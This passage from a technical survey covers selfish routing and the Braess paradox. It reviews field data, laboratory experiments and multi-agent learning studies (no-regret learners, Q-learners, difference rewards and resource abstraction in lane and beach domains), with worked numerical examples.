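The waste depends on the amount of traffic as well as on the roads. In model networks where travel time rises linearly with traffic, Youn and colleagues find that the ratio is close to 1 when traffic is very light, because drivers barely delay one another. It approaches 1 again when traffic is very heavy, because the constant part of each travel time becomes negligible and travel time is then nearly proportional to traffic. The waste is greatest in between, when the delay from traffic is roughly as large as the travel time on an empty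 road.

Youn and colleagues also closed one street at a time in their models. In Boston, closing any one of 6 road segments, out of 246, shortened the average trip at equilibrium. London had 7 such segments and New York had 12. All the traffic in these simulations has the same origin and destination, and Youn and colleagues acknowledge that a street that slows one journey may be useful for others.

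Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used recorded trips instead. More than 50,000 students in Singapore wore location sensors for a week as part of a national science project. Monnot and colleagues compared the students' morning trips to school with the fastest trips that Google Directions offered. In total, the recorded trips took 1.11 times as long as the fastest ones in heavy traffic and 1.22 times as long in light traffic. For public transport alone the ratio was about 1, and for cars it was 1.40 in heavy traffic and 1.94 in light traffic.

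Monnot and colleagues treat these figures as lower and upper bounds on the price of anarchy, but neither isolates the waste from selfish routing. In Pigou's example, the price of anarchy is 4/3, yet the heavy-traffic ratio would be 1 because every driver is already on the fastest route given the traffic. A heavy-traffic ratio of 1.40 therefore suggests that car trips missed the fastest route or lost time in some other way. The light-traffic ratio, by contrast, counts all congestion as waste, including congestion no planner could remove.

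*Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020), a later study of students in Singapore, cites upper bounds from 2017 of 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. It cautions that students may not represent the whole population.

The recorded trips give some evidence on whether commuters are near an equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood at about the same time, for the same school and by the same means of transport. After excluding the fastest student in each group and the most extreme 5% of differences, they found that the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest. Among students who used the same means of transport every morning, about 94% also kept to the same route. Commuters at an equilibrium would keep to their routes, but they might also do so out of habit.

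### People on the Braess network

Field evidence for the Braess paradox is mostly anecdotal. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) mentions a report that major road improvements in central Stuttgart failed to bring the expected benefits. In a laboratory, experimenters can control the travel costs and the number of drivers, and see whether people keep using a link that harms them all.

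In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009), 108 students played the game in six groups of 18. The roads O–A and B–D cost each driver 10 points for every driver on them, and the other two roads cost 210 points however many drivers use them. Without a link between A and B, nine drivers take each route at equilibrium and pay 300 points each. With a free link from A to B, all 18 use it and pay 360 each. This is the only pure equilibrium, because O–A and B–D never cost more than 180 points, so any driver not using the link would save points by switching to it. The optimum with the link is slightly below 298 points per driver, with two to four drivers using it.

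In each round, participants received 420 points minus their travel cost, so at equilibrium each would earn 120 points without the link and 60 with it. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, while the other three played in the opposite order. After every round, participants learned how many people had taken each route and their own earnings.

The order made no difference. Without the link, an average of 9.02 participants took one route and 8.98 the other. With it, an average of 14.82 crossed and about three stayed on the outer routes, according to figures reproduced for comparison with language models in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025). At these average loads a trip costs about 337 points, so over all 40 rounds participants lost roughly 60% as much from the link as the equilibrium predicts. The loss grew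 as they gained experience. By round 40 everyone in all six groups crossed, according to *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007).

Once everyone in a group was crossing, each participant earned 60 points a round, half of what they would have earned if no one had used the link. Rapoport, Gisches and Mak (2022) argue in *Strategic Decisions in Directed Networks* that cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups because players are anonymous and can't reward or punish one another individually. Players therefore tend to treat the rest of the group as part of their environment, whereas in two-person games each player can respond directly to the other's actions.

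The same link can be helpful or harmful depending on the number of drivers. An earlier experiment from the same research programme used groups of 10, 20 and 40. With the costs above, the equilibria are:

| Drivers | Cost each without the link | Cost each with the link | Drivers crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 200 | 10 |
| 18 | 300 | 360 | 18 |
| 20 | 310 | 400 | 20 |
| 40 | 410 | 410 to 420 | 0 to 2 |

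Groups of 10 quickly converged on crossing the link, which was also the best outcome for them. Groups of 20 converged on it more slowly and lost half their possible earnings. In groups of 40, about 90% of the participants stayed off the link because both congestible roads were already too busy for crossing to increase their earnings.

The evidence from larger networks is more mixed. In a second experiment from 2009, new links brought the number of routes to five. After 80 rounds, only about two thirds of the participants were on the equilibrium routes. The rest kept to the original routes, which would have been better for everyone if all had used them. Gisches and Rapoport later added two free links to a network with four routes, which raised the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240 points. In ten groups of 18, average route choices did converge to equilibrium, whether participants saw everyone's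 choices or only the traffic on their own route.

Aoki and colleagues also asked participants which network they preferred. In their experiment, 144 students in Japan, again in groups of 18, played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it. In the control groups, average earnings fell from 95.54 points a round to 46.51, close to the equilibrium predictions of 100 and 40. Before trying the link, 83 of the 144 students preferred the network that included it. Afterward only 10 did, although most students had kept using it. All eight groups then played another 40 rounds without the link, and their earnings returned to about 96 points a round.

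## What learning agents do in place of the equilibrium

The students in the Braess experiments ended up close to the equilibrium, but artificial agents that learn from experience often do not. Whether their outcome is better or worse than the equilibrium depends on the learning rule and the network.

### Learning without regret

An agent's regret is how much worse it did than if it had chosen the best single option and stuck to it. Suppose a bridge takes 6 and 14 minutes on alternate mornings, while a ring road always takes 10. Over four mornings, a driver who takes the ring road on the bridge's good days and the bridge on its bad days spends 48 minutes. Either road alone would have taken 40, so the driver's regret is 8 minutes, or 2 per morning. A driver with perfect foresight could have taken the faster road each morning and spent only 32 minutes, but regret is not measured against that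 total.

A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the other agents do. If all agents learn this way, they may keep switching forever, but the frequencies of the different outcomes approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over outcomes under which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one option. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent must also want to follow its recommendation after seeing it. The frequencies approach a correlated equilibrium if the agents eliminate swap regret, which also counts what a driver would have saved by taking the ring road on exactly those mornings when they took the bridge.

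Price of anarchy bounds can survive all this switching, as Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, shows. Write C(s) for the total cost of an outcome s, and let s* be the optimum. Now let each agent in turn, while the others stay put, switch from its choice in s to its choice in s*, and add up the costs that the switching agents would pay. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

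sum of the switching agents' costs ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s)

If s is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the sum on the left. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*). For linear travel times and finitely many agents, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 satisfy the condition, which gives the known bound of 5/2.

The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to establish that no agent would do better by switching to its choice in s*. No-regret learners satisfy the same condition on average over time, since their choice in s* is one of the fixed options that regret is measured against. Their average total cost is therefore at most 5/2 times the optimum in the long run. If the agents' average regrets add up to R per round, the same algebra gives a bound of 5/2 · C(s*) + 3/2 · R.

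However, agents can stay within a cost bound without playing sensibly. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct no-regret algorithms that converge to playing only dominated options, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. They also prove that the equilibria behind the worst-case bounds in congestion games are unstable. For example, in the detour equilibrium of Ana, Ben and Cleo, each driver is indifferent between the two routes only if both of the others are certain to take the detour. If there is any chance that one of them won't, the driver's own route is faster on average, so learners who randomise even slightly will drift away from the detours.

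For such learners, 5/2 is too pessimistic. Other learners can do much worse than the price of anarchy suggests.

### Overshooting on two roads

Multiplicative weights is one of the most widely used no-regret methods. Each agent keeps a probability for each road. After every round, it multiplies each probability by (1 − η) raised to the power of that road's cost, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1 and must shrink over time for the no-regret guarantee to hold.

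*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies what happens if η stays fixed. Its simplest case has two agents and two identical roads. If both agents start on the same road and react strongly to congestion, they keep switching roads together, like the three drivers in the earlier example who all changed roads every morning.

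Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, extend the analysis to continuous traffic. If each road's travel time is proportional to its load, and a share x of the drivers use the first road today, then tomorrow's share is

x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b)))

Here b is the first road's share at equilibrium, and a measures how strongly drivers react. The value of a grows with the learning rate and with total traffic, because more traffic means larger differences in travel time.

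If two roads are identical (b = 1/2), a = 10, and 55% of drivers start on the first road, that road's share on the following days is 43%, 61%, 34%, 71%, 23% and 82%. The swings grow until the share alternates between about 14% and 86%. Two agents with identical starting probabilities follow the same path in the example of Palaiopanos and colleagues, where η is almost 1.

Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − a · b(1 − b). With these numbers the factor is −1.5, so each round moves the traffic to the other side of the equilibrium, 1.5 times as far from it as before. At a = 6 the factor would be −0.5 and the swings would die out. The equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for an even split.

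On these roads the equilibrium is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. But when the share of drivers on one road alternates between 14% and 86%, drivers spend about 50% more time travelling than they would at the optimum. As a grows, on any given day nearly everyone uses the same road, and the average cost approaches twice the optimum. The average share on each road is still exactly the equilibrium share, so an experimenter who looked only at average loads would conclude that the drivers had reached equilibrium.

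This is consistent with Roughgarden's theorem because these drivers have regret. At a = 10, a driver who stayed on either road throughout would spend a third less time travelling than the others.

Chotibut and colleagues prove that enough traffic always leads to chaos if the roads differ so that the equilibrium split is uneven. The system then has cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate, which makes long-run prediction practically impossible. For a 70–30 split, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a ≈ 9.5. As traffic increases, a two-day cycle gives way to a four-day cycle and then to chaos. Even then, the average shares are exactly 70% and 30%.

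A small change to the learning rule can prevent this. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that if agents multiply each probability by 1 − η · cost instead, the expected potential falls in every round until play stops changing. This holds in every congestion game, even if agents have different fixed learning rates. However, η times the largest possible cost must stay below 1, so agents must learn more slowly when congestion is heavier.

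Shrinking the learning rate over time also works eventually, but Chotibut and colleagues note that with many agents the cost guarantee may apply only after a very long chaotic period. If traffic slowly grows in the meantime, the chaos may never stop. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) finds the same instability in a wider family of regret-minimising rules with fixed learning rates.

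Crowding onto one road does more harm when travel time rises steeply with load. If travel time rises with the p-th power of the load, putting everyone on one of two identical roads makes the average trip 2^p times as long as an even split would. For p = 4 that is 16 times the optimum, whereas the price of anarchy for continuous traffic is at most about 2.15. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learners can have average travel times this long. They add that the usual convergence proofs avoid this result by assuming learning rates scaled down by the highest possible congestion, which leaves agents in large populations barely responsive to delays.

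At the same η, an agent that measures delays in seconds reacts 60 times as strongly as one that measures them in minutes. These models assume that every driver reconsiders after every trip, so they probably overstate how sharply human commuters would swing between routes. The assumption is more realistic for software agents running the same code.

### Q-learners on the Braess network

When the equilibrium is already optimal, learners who miss it can only lose. The Braess network is the opposite case. If shares u and d of the drivers take the two outer routes and a share c cross the link, the average trip takes

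2 − (2ud + uc + dc) hours

The average travel time is 2 hours at equilibrium, and no outcome can make it longer. Learners who use a mixture of routes will have a shorter average, whatever their reasons for mixing them.

No-regret learners don't do better than the equilibrium. If u and d are the shares of drivers on the two outer routes, then with continuous traffic a driver on the first would save u hours by crossing and a driver on the second would save d hours. Drivers' average regret for not always crossing is therefore u² + d² hours per trip. This regret can shrink to zero only if almost everyone crosses almost all the time. At the optimum, where u and d are both 1/2, it is half an hour per trip. Agents can therefore do better than the equilibrium only if they keep missing a chance to save time.

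Q-learners do miss the equilibrium. Carissimo (2024), in *Counter-intuitive effects of Q-learning exploration in a congestion dilemma*, had 100 Q-learners play this game repeatedly with a learning rate α of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.8, and found average travel times below the equilibrium's. Because of the discount factor, an agent adds 0.8 times its highest estimate to each reward before updating. On a route that the agent keeps choosing, this slows learning to an effective rate of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The agents never stopped exploring, and low exploration rates gave the shortest travel times, with the minimum at ε = 0.01. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics*, had already found two-player games in which Q-learners never settle and earn more on average than at any Nash equilibrium.

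The follow-up by Carissimo and colleagues, *Cycles and collusion*, explains where the gain comes from. They dropped the discount factor, fixed the exploration rate at 0.01 and ran 100 agents for 100,000 rounds, 40 times for each setting. Travel times moved in cycles, dropping suddenly from the equilibrium towards the optimum and then gradually climbing back.

The cycles arise because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the route it has just taken. In a simplified version, all 100 agents are crossing and every trip takes 2 hours. Many of them last tried an outer route when a few others were not crossing, so their estimate for that route is still slightly under 2 hours. Once crossing takes the full 2 hours, many agents switch to the outer routes at the same time. If everyone switched and split evenly between the outer routes, trips would take 1.5 hours.

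The agents still estimate the link at about 2 hours, although a lone driver could now cross in about 1. An agent discovers this only by exploring, and with three routes and ε = 0.01 it tries the link at random about once in 300 trips. At a learning rate of 0.6, one such trip lowers its estimate from 2 hours to 1.4, which is shorter than the outer routes, so the agent returns to the link. Among 100 agents, one tries the link at random about every three rounds. The link gradually fills up again, and the average trip lengthens towards 2 hours.

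Exploration helps only if it is rare enough to leave most estimates out of date. In the simulations, learning rates between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the lowest average travel times. At a rate of 0.01, the cycles were much longer and included long stretches close to the equilibrium. Agents that started at the equilibrium showed a similar pattern, so random starting estimates alone don't explain the gain.

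The benefit disappears if agents also learn about routes they didn't take. Carissimo and colleagues gave them a second learning rate, β, for those routes. When β equals α, every estimate is equally up to date and the cycles can vanish, leaving the agents at the equilibrium. A traffic service that showed every driver the current travel time on every route could have the same effect.

The good results also require identical agents, which no one has an incentive to create when different people design the agents. If everyone else uses the socially best learning rate of about 0.6, a designer can shorten their own agent's trips by choosing about 0.01. If everyone else explores at a rate of 0.01, a designer's agent does better by exploring more. In the simulations, whichever learning rate or exploration rate the designers shared, at least one would want to change it. When designers choose selfishly,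 their agents do little or no better than the equilibrium.

The abrupt switching may matter as well. These agents always take the route with the best estimate unless they are exploring, so a tiny change in an estimate can move an agent completely. Hussain, Belardinelli and Paccagnan, in *The impact of exploration on convergence and performance of multi-agent Q-learning dynamics*, study a smooth version of Q-learning and prove that, in any network game, exploration brings the agents close to an equilibrium. (In such games, agents play against their neighbours in a network, so the result doesn't directly cover road traffic.)

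### When some agents learn faster

All the agents in these simulations normally learn at the same speed. Michailidis and colleagues study what happens when agents learn at different speeds, using a Braess network with one destination and two starting points, each with 100 agents. Without the extra link, the total cost is 300 at both the equilibrium and the optimum. Adding the link raises the total cost at equilibrium to 400 and leaves the optimum at 300.

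The agents play 10,000 rounds, and their exploration rate falls exponentially. Michailidis and colleagues keep the average learning rate at 0.2 but vary the ratio of the two groups' learning rates from 5:1 to 1:5. At 5:1, the rates are about 0.33 and 0.07.

The price of learning measures efficiency as the current total cost relative to the optimum. On this network it is 1 at the optimum and 4/3 at the equilibrium with the link. When both groups learn equally fast, the agents settle between the two, and neither group has a lasting advantage. When the speeds differ, the price of learning is similar, but the faster group has shorter trips throughout training and at the end. A single efficiency figure would not show this gap, which is widest when the speeds are most unequal.

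Their second model is a simplified version of the Amsterdam metro. One group travels to Centraal station from Sloterdijk in the west and the other from Bijlmer Arena in the east, with possible routes through Zuid and Amstel. Each link takes twice as long when full as when empty. Michailidis and colleagues compare the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the current network, and a hypothetical extension linking the west to Amstel. In all three, the equilibrium is also the optimum:

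| Network | Total cost at equilibrium | Average cost from the west minus the east |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| Current network | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| With the western link to Amstel | 6,648 | 4.52 |

In theory, each new line makes travel both faster and fairer, but the learning agents take time to reach that result. With equal learning rates, the price of learning first rises well above 1 and then returns to 1. On the current network, the gap between the groups keeps oscillating instead of settling at its equilibrium level.

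When learning rates are very unequal, the price of learning on the first two networks stays well above 1 for thousands of rounds before falling to 1. When the eastern group learns faster on the current network, western commuters end up with longer trips than they would have at either the equilibrium or the optimum. With the hypothetical link, some ratios of learning rates keep the price of learning above 1 permanently, so the agents never get its full benefit.

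When agents fail to reach the equilibrium, they save time on the Braess network but lose time in Amsterdam. A price of learning of 1.1 would therefore be a success on the Braess network but a failure in Amsterdam. Slower learners can end up worse off on both networks. Michailidis and colleagues suggest helping them with targeted communication, real-time travel information or phased openings, but don't test any of these. An earlier version of the study, by Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2025), varied how much the groups explored instead of how fast they learned.

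### What an experiment with learners should report

Exploration can make a useless mechanism look good. Suppose agents on the Braess network have fully learned to cross, but still choose one of the three routes at random with probability ε. With continuous traffic, the average trip would then take:

| Exploration rate ε | Drivers crossing | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 120 minutes |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 119.6 minutes |
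| 0.1 | 93.3% | 116.1 minutes |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 103.3 minutes |
| 1 | 33.3% | 93.3 minutes |

The optimum is 90 minutes, so agents that choose entirely at random close almost nine tenths of the gap between equilibrium and optimum. Many experiments start with a high exploration rate and reduce it over time. If such an experiment includes a recommender and averages over the early rounds, the measured travel times will be far below the equilibrium's, even if every agent ignores the recommendations. At a constant exploration rate of 0.01, random choices directly reduce travel time by less than half a minute, so a larger gain must come from the way the agents learn.

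An experimenter needs to report the exploration schedule, travel times throughout the run, and results from a control run in which the same learners play without the mechanism, because the equilibrium alone is too easy a benchmark on this network. The experimenter also needs to report loads for each round, because average loads can match the equilibrium exactly while drivers swing from one road to the other. If the learners cycle, the measurements must cover several complete cycles, since a short window might catch only the good part of one.

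Experimenters should check the final state separately, after exploration has ended. In their study of recommendations, Carissimo and colleagues find that Q-learners whose exploration falls to zero can end up between the equilibrium and the optimum even without recommendations. This gain outlasts exploration, but it may depend on agents that have stopped trying the link and still estimate that it is slow. The experimenter can test this by moving one agent to another route while the others keep theirs. If that agent's trip gets shorter, the outcome isn't an equilibrium, and a little renewed exploration could undo it.

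## Choosing among lanes: many agents and the rewards they are given

The Q-learners in the previous section had their own travel time as the reward. Agents can also be trained with other rewards, and in the 2000s and 2010s researchers compared different rewards in a simple model of motorway lanes. The model comes from *Traffic Congestion Management as a Learning Agent Coordination Problem* by Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2009). In this model, drivers have to spread themselves over lanes of different capacities without communicating, so any coordination has to come from the rewards.

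### The Traffic Lane Domain

Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, call this model the Traffic Lane Domain. Each lane has a capacity ψ and a weight w, which stands for how much drivers like the lane. Every car is a Q-learner, and an episode runs as follows:

1. The cars start evenly spread over the lanes.
2. Each car observes which lane it is in.
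3. It stays there or moves one lane to the left or right.
4. Once all the cars have chosen, each receives a reward and updates its estimates.
5. After a fixed number of such steps, usually five, the cars return to their starting lanes.

A car in a lane with load x gets

- w · e^(−1) if x ≤ ψ
- w · e^(−x/ψ) if x > ψ

The reward in a lane is about 0.37 times the weight for any number of cars up to the lane's capacity, and it shrinks exponentially above that. The score for the whole system is the sum of these rewards, counted once per lane rather than once per car.

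Suppose five cars share a slow lane with weight 1 and capacity 4, and a fast lane with weight 5 and capacity 2:

| Cars in slow and fast lane | Reward in slow lane | Reward in fast lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.37 | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| 0 and 5 | – | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The fast lane always gives a higher reward than the slow one, even with all five cars in it, so selfish cars all end up there. The best score is possible only with at most two cars in the fast lane.

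If cars could jump straight to any lane, this would be an ordinary one-shot congestion game, and a car would need only one estimate per lane. Because cars can move only to a neighbouring lane, the value of a move depends on where the car is and where it can go next. Each lane is therefore a state, with its own estimates for going left, staying and going right, which makes 27 estimates on a nine-lane road. After a car moves from lane s to lane s′ by action a and gets reward r, it updates

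Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new lane. Malialis and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1, so future rewards count in full. A car can then learn to cross a crowded lane to reach a better one beyond it, which it would never do if it looked only at the next reward. Starting positions matter too. In five steps a car in the first of nine lanes can get no further than the sixth.

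The Beach Problem Domain has the same three moves, but the agents are tourists choosing a section of beach. All sections have the same capacity ψ, and each tourist on a section with attendance x gets a reward of x · e^(−x/ψ). With a capacity of 6, the reward is 0.85 for a tourist alone, 2.21 for each of six tourists and 0.71 for each of twenty. A tourist therefore does poorly on an almost empty section as well as on an overcrowded one, whereas a car loses nothing by having a lane to itself.

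### Four ways to reward a car

With a local reward, each car gets the reward of its own lane. This is the selfish case, and it sends all five cars in the example into the fast lane.

With a global reward, every car gets the whole system's score. No car can then gain at the system's expense, but the reward is very hard to learn from. If 500 cars each explore 5% of the time, about 25 act at random at every step, and the score may fall after a car makes a good move because of what the others did.

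A difference reward removes most of this noise. It is the system's score minus the score the system would have had without the car:

D = G − G without the car

With three cars in the fast lane and two in the slow lane, the score is 1.484. Without one of the cars in the fast lane, it would be 2.207, so that car's difference reward is −0.72. If the car moves to the slow lane, which has room to spare, its difference reward becomes 0. Its reward and the score both rise by 0.72. The two changes are always equal because the subtracted term, the score without the car, doesn't depend on what the car does. In effect, the score is a potential function like Rosenthal's, except that the agents raise it instead of lowering it.

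Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008), in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, say that a reward should be both aligned with the system's score and sensitive to the agent's own actions, two properties that usually conflict. A global reward is aligned but not sensitive, while a local reward is sensitive but often not aligned. In early experiments on departure times and routes, Tumer and Agogino found that agents with rewards designed to combine the two properties reached 93–96% of the best possible performance. Agents with the global reward reached 63–68%, barely more than the 62–64% from choosing at random, and agents with local rewards reached 48–72%.

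Malialis and colleagues proposed a fourth option, resource abstraction. The designer sorts the lanes into groups and treats each group as one lane, with the total capacity and load of its members and their average weight. A car in a lane within its capacity still gets the local reward. A car in an overcrowded lane gets the negative of the reward formula applied to the whole group. If the two lanes in the example form one group, it has weight 3, capacity 6 and load 5, so each car in an overcrowded fast lane gets −3/e, or −1.10. A car in the slow lane gets 0.37, so cars leave the fast lane until only two remain.

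### The same sum as a toll

A difference reward is based on the same calculation as a marginal-cost toll, which charges each driver for the delay they cause others. In the ten-driver game, a bridge with k drivers takes k minutes, so its drivers spend k² minutes in total. Without one of them, the others would spend (k − 1)² minutes. That driver therefore adds 2k − 1 minutes, of which k are their own travel and k − 1 are delay to others.

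The toll on the bridge is worth k − 1 minutes, so a selfish driver treats the trip as taking 2k − 1 minutes. If the score is total travel time with a minus sign, the difference reward is −(2k − 1), the same number with a minus sign. A driver on the ring road adds 10 minutes to the total and delays nobody. A fifth driver will join the bridge, because the trip counts as 9 minutes, but a sixth won't, because it would count as 11. The toll therefore produces the optimal five-five split.

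*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a guide to the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, applies the same toll to continuous traffic. It concludes that if independent learners do worse than a central planner by the amount the theory predicts, the learning algorithm is working properly, and closing the gap requires a toll rather than a better algorithm.

The schemes differ in what the designer has to know:

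| Scheme | What the designer needs |
|---|---|
| Local reward | The load, capacity and weight of the car's own lane |
| Global reward | The same for every lane |
| Difference reward | How the score would change if one agent were absent |
| Resource abstraction | The load, capacity and weight of every lane in a group, and a good way to group them |
| Marginal-cost toll | How much each extra driver slows a road, and how drivers value time against money |

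The last item is difficult for a toll. In *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020) study learning drivers who weigh time and money differently, and they had to add a mechanism to make drivers report their preferences truthfully.

A difference reward needs no prices, but the designer has to work out what would have happened without the agent. In the lane domain this only means lowering one lane's load by one, but in a detailed traffic simulator it can mean running the whole day again for every agent. Psarou, Rams and colleagues calculate in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) that training 400 autonomous vehicles for 10,000 simulated days would need four million extra simulations.

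The larger difference is that a toll works on drivers who remain selfish, while a difference reward works only if the agents' owners let the designer decide what the agents pursue. In the five-car example, with three cars in the slow lane and two in the fast lane, the owner of a car in the slow lane could switch it back to the local reward. The car would then move to the fast lane and get 1.12 instead of 0.37.

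Owners as a group may still be better off accepting the scheme. In Tumer and colleagues' 2008 experiments, drivers chose when to leave, and those who couldn't get through a congested time slot moved into the next one. Under the harsher of the two congestion models, if 300 drivers chose a slot with a capacity of 250, only 205 got through. Drivers who learned from a difference reward based on everyone's punctuality ended up more punctual than drivers who each pursued their own punctuality.

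Such rewards can also help when there is no conflict to resolve. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers with two routes, where it was best for everyone to take the shorter one. Ten of the drivers then switched to autonomous vehicles that had to learn their routes from scratch. When the vehicles used a form of deep Q-learning and were rewarded only for reducing their own travel time, they failed to find a route choice that was in their own interest. Their trips averaged 64.1 seconds and the human drivers' trips 70.3. Adding a heavily weighted term for the delay the vehicles caused one another reduced the averages to 56.8 seconds for the vehicles and 50.9 for the human drivers.

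### Five hundred cars on nine lanes

Malialis and colleagues tested all four rewards with 500 cars on nine lanes:

| Lane | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 167 | 83 | 33 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 83 | 167 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The lanes can hold 609 cars, so they have room for every car. The weights add up to 48, and the best possible score is 48/e, or 17.66. The cars trained for 10,000 episodes, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and an exploration rate that started at 0.05, both declining slowly. The results are averages over 30 runs.

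Resource abstraction achieved the best possible score. Difference rewards scored somewhat lower, but both scored far higher than local and global rewards. Doubling the episode length to ten steps, enough for a car to cross the whole road, changed little.

Malialis and colleagues then simulated accidents at episode 2,000 that halved the capacity of lanes 3 and 9 and changed which lanes drivers preferred. They also reset the exploration rate to its initial value. Cars with local rewards never returned to their earlier score, while those using resource abstraction recovered completely. In another test, a quarter of the drivers always stayed in their starting lane. Resource abstraction still did better than difference rewards, and performance didn't fall much with either method.

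With 1,000 cars, the lanes no longer have room for everyone. The best score is then 17.33, with 558 cars in lane 1 and every other lane exactly full. Difference rewards have a weakness here, because an outcome can be bad even though no single car can improve it. Suppose the 558 cars crowd into lane 9 instead, which has ten times the weight. The score is only 14.33, but one car leaving lane 9 would raise it very little by relieving that lane and lower it slightly more by pushing another lane over capacity. Hundreds of cars would have to move together to improve the score.

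### A second look, and linked roads

In the beach domain, Malialis and colleagues put 100 tourists on six sections with a capacity of six each. The best score, 11.04, comes from putting 70 tourists on one section and six on each of the others. When episodes had five steps, every grouping they tried beat difference rewards, which reached the best score only with 15 steps or more.

Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the five-step experiment and could not confirm this, finding difference rewards among the best methods. They also noticed that the 2016 paper gave the difference reward on a section with x tourists and capacity c as x · e^(−x/c) − x · e^(−(x−1)/c), when the factor x in the second term should be x − 1. The mistaken formula penalizes every tourist, most heavily on a section with exactly the ideal attendance.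 If the original experiments used it, it would explain the poor result. The copy of the 2016 paper now online has the correct formula but still reports the old finding.

Rădulescu and colleagues also explained why resource abstraction does well. The penalty is harshest when a section first exceeds its capacity, and it fades towards zero as more tourists arrive. It is also harsher in larger groups. When the rest of the beach is full, the first tourist over capacity gets about −2 on a section that forms its own group, but about −11 on a section in a group of five. Tourists therefore crowd into the smallest group, where the penalty soon becomes negligible, and stay out of the others. The experiments support this explanation, since every grouping that contained a single-section group reached the top score, while two groups of three did worst among the groupings. A designer who puts one section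 in its own group has largely chosen which section the agents will overcrowd, and needs to know beforehand that overcrowding one section is the best solution.

Rădulescu and colleagues built the Road Network Domain to test the method where the answer is less obvious. Fifty drivers each travel from A to D by one of three routes, ABD, ACD or ABCD. The network has the same shape as the Braess network, and each road segment is a resource that several routes may share. A driver's local reward is the sum of the rewards on the segments they use.

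With the beach formula and a capacity of 5 on every segment, the best possible score is 5.22. One way to reach it is to send four drivers along ABD, four along ABCD and the other 42 along ACD. Segment AB then carries eight drivers, moderately above its capacity, and BD and BC carry four each, just below theirs. No grouping can produce this split, because resource abstraction can only steer agents towards overcrowding some resources and filling the rest. None of the groupings that Rădulescu and colleagues tried reached the optimum, whether they grouped routes or segments. The one that separated ABCD from the two outer routes did worse than local or global rewards, because crowding ABCD also congests both of the other routes.

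They then switched to the lane formula and gave AC and BD higher weights. This made overcrowding ABCD the optimal solution, and the grouping that had done worst now reached it. Difference rewards reached the optimum in both versions, without anyone guessing the solution in advance. The network is tiny, but the result favours difference rewards whenever a designer can compute the effect of removing an agent and doesn't already know which distribution of traffic is good.

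### What the score measures

In both older domains, the best outcome with too many agents is to put all the surplus on one resource and keep the others at capacity. Under the exponential curve, a badly overcrowded lane's reward is already close to zero, so further cars do almost no additional harm. On the roads in earlier sections, each extra car adds at least as much total delay as the one before, so a planner spreads traffic out, which is close to the opposite of what an agent learns when it learns to coordinate in the Traffic Lane Domain.

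The lane domain has a further flaw. Its score adds up lanes, not cars, so an empty lane counts as a complete success. These are three possible outcomes with 500 cars on the nine lanes:

| Outcome | Score by lane | Total reward of all cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best lanes filled to capacity, other cars in lanes of weight 1 | 17.66 | 1,160 |
| Selfish equilibrium, if cars can choose any lane | about 12.1 | about 920 |
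| All 500 cars in lane 1 | 17.34 | 25 |

A high score in this domain is weak evidence that traffic is flowing well. Putting every car into lane 1, at three times its capacity, earns 98% of the best score. The selfish equilibrium earns only 69%, although its drivers receive nearly 40 times as much reward. With 1,000 cars, the outcome counted as optimal leaves more than half of them in a lane at over three times its capacity.

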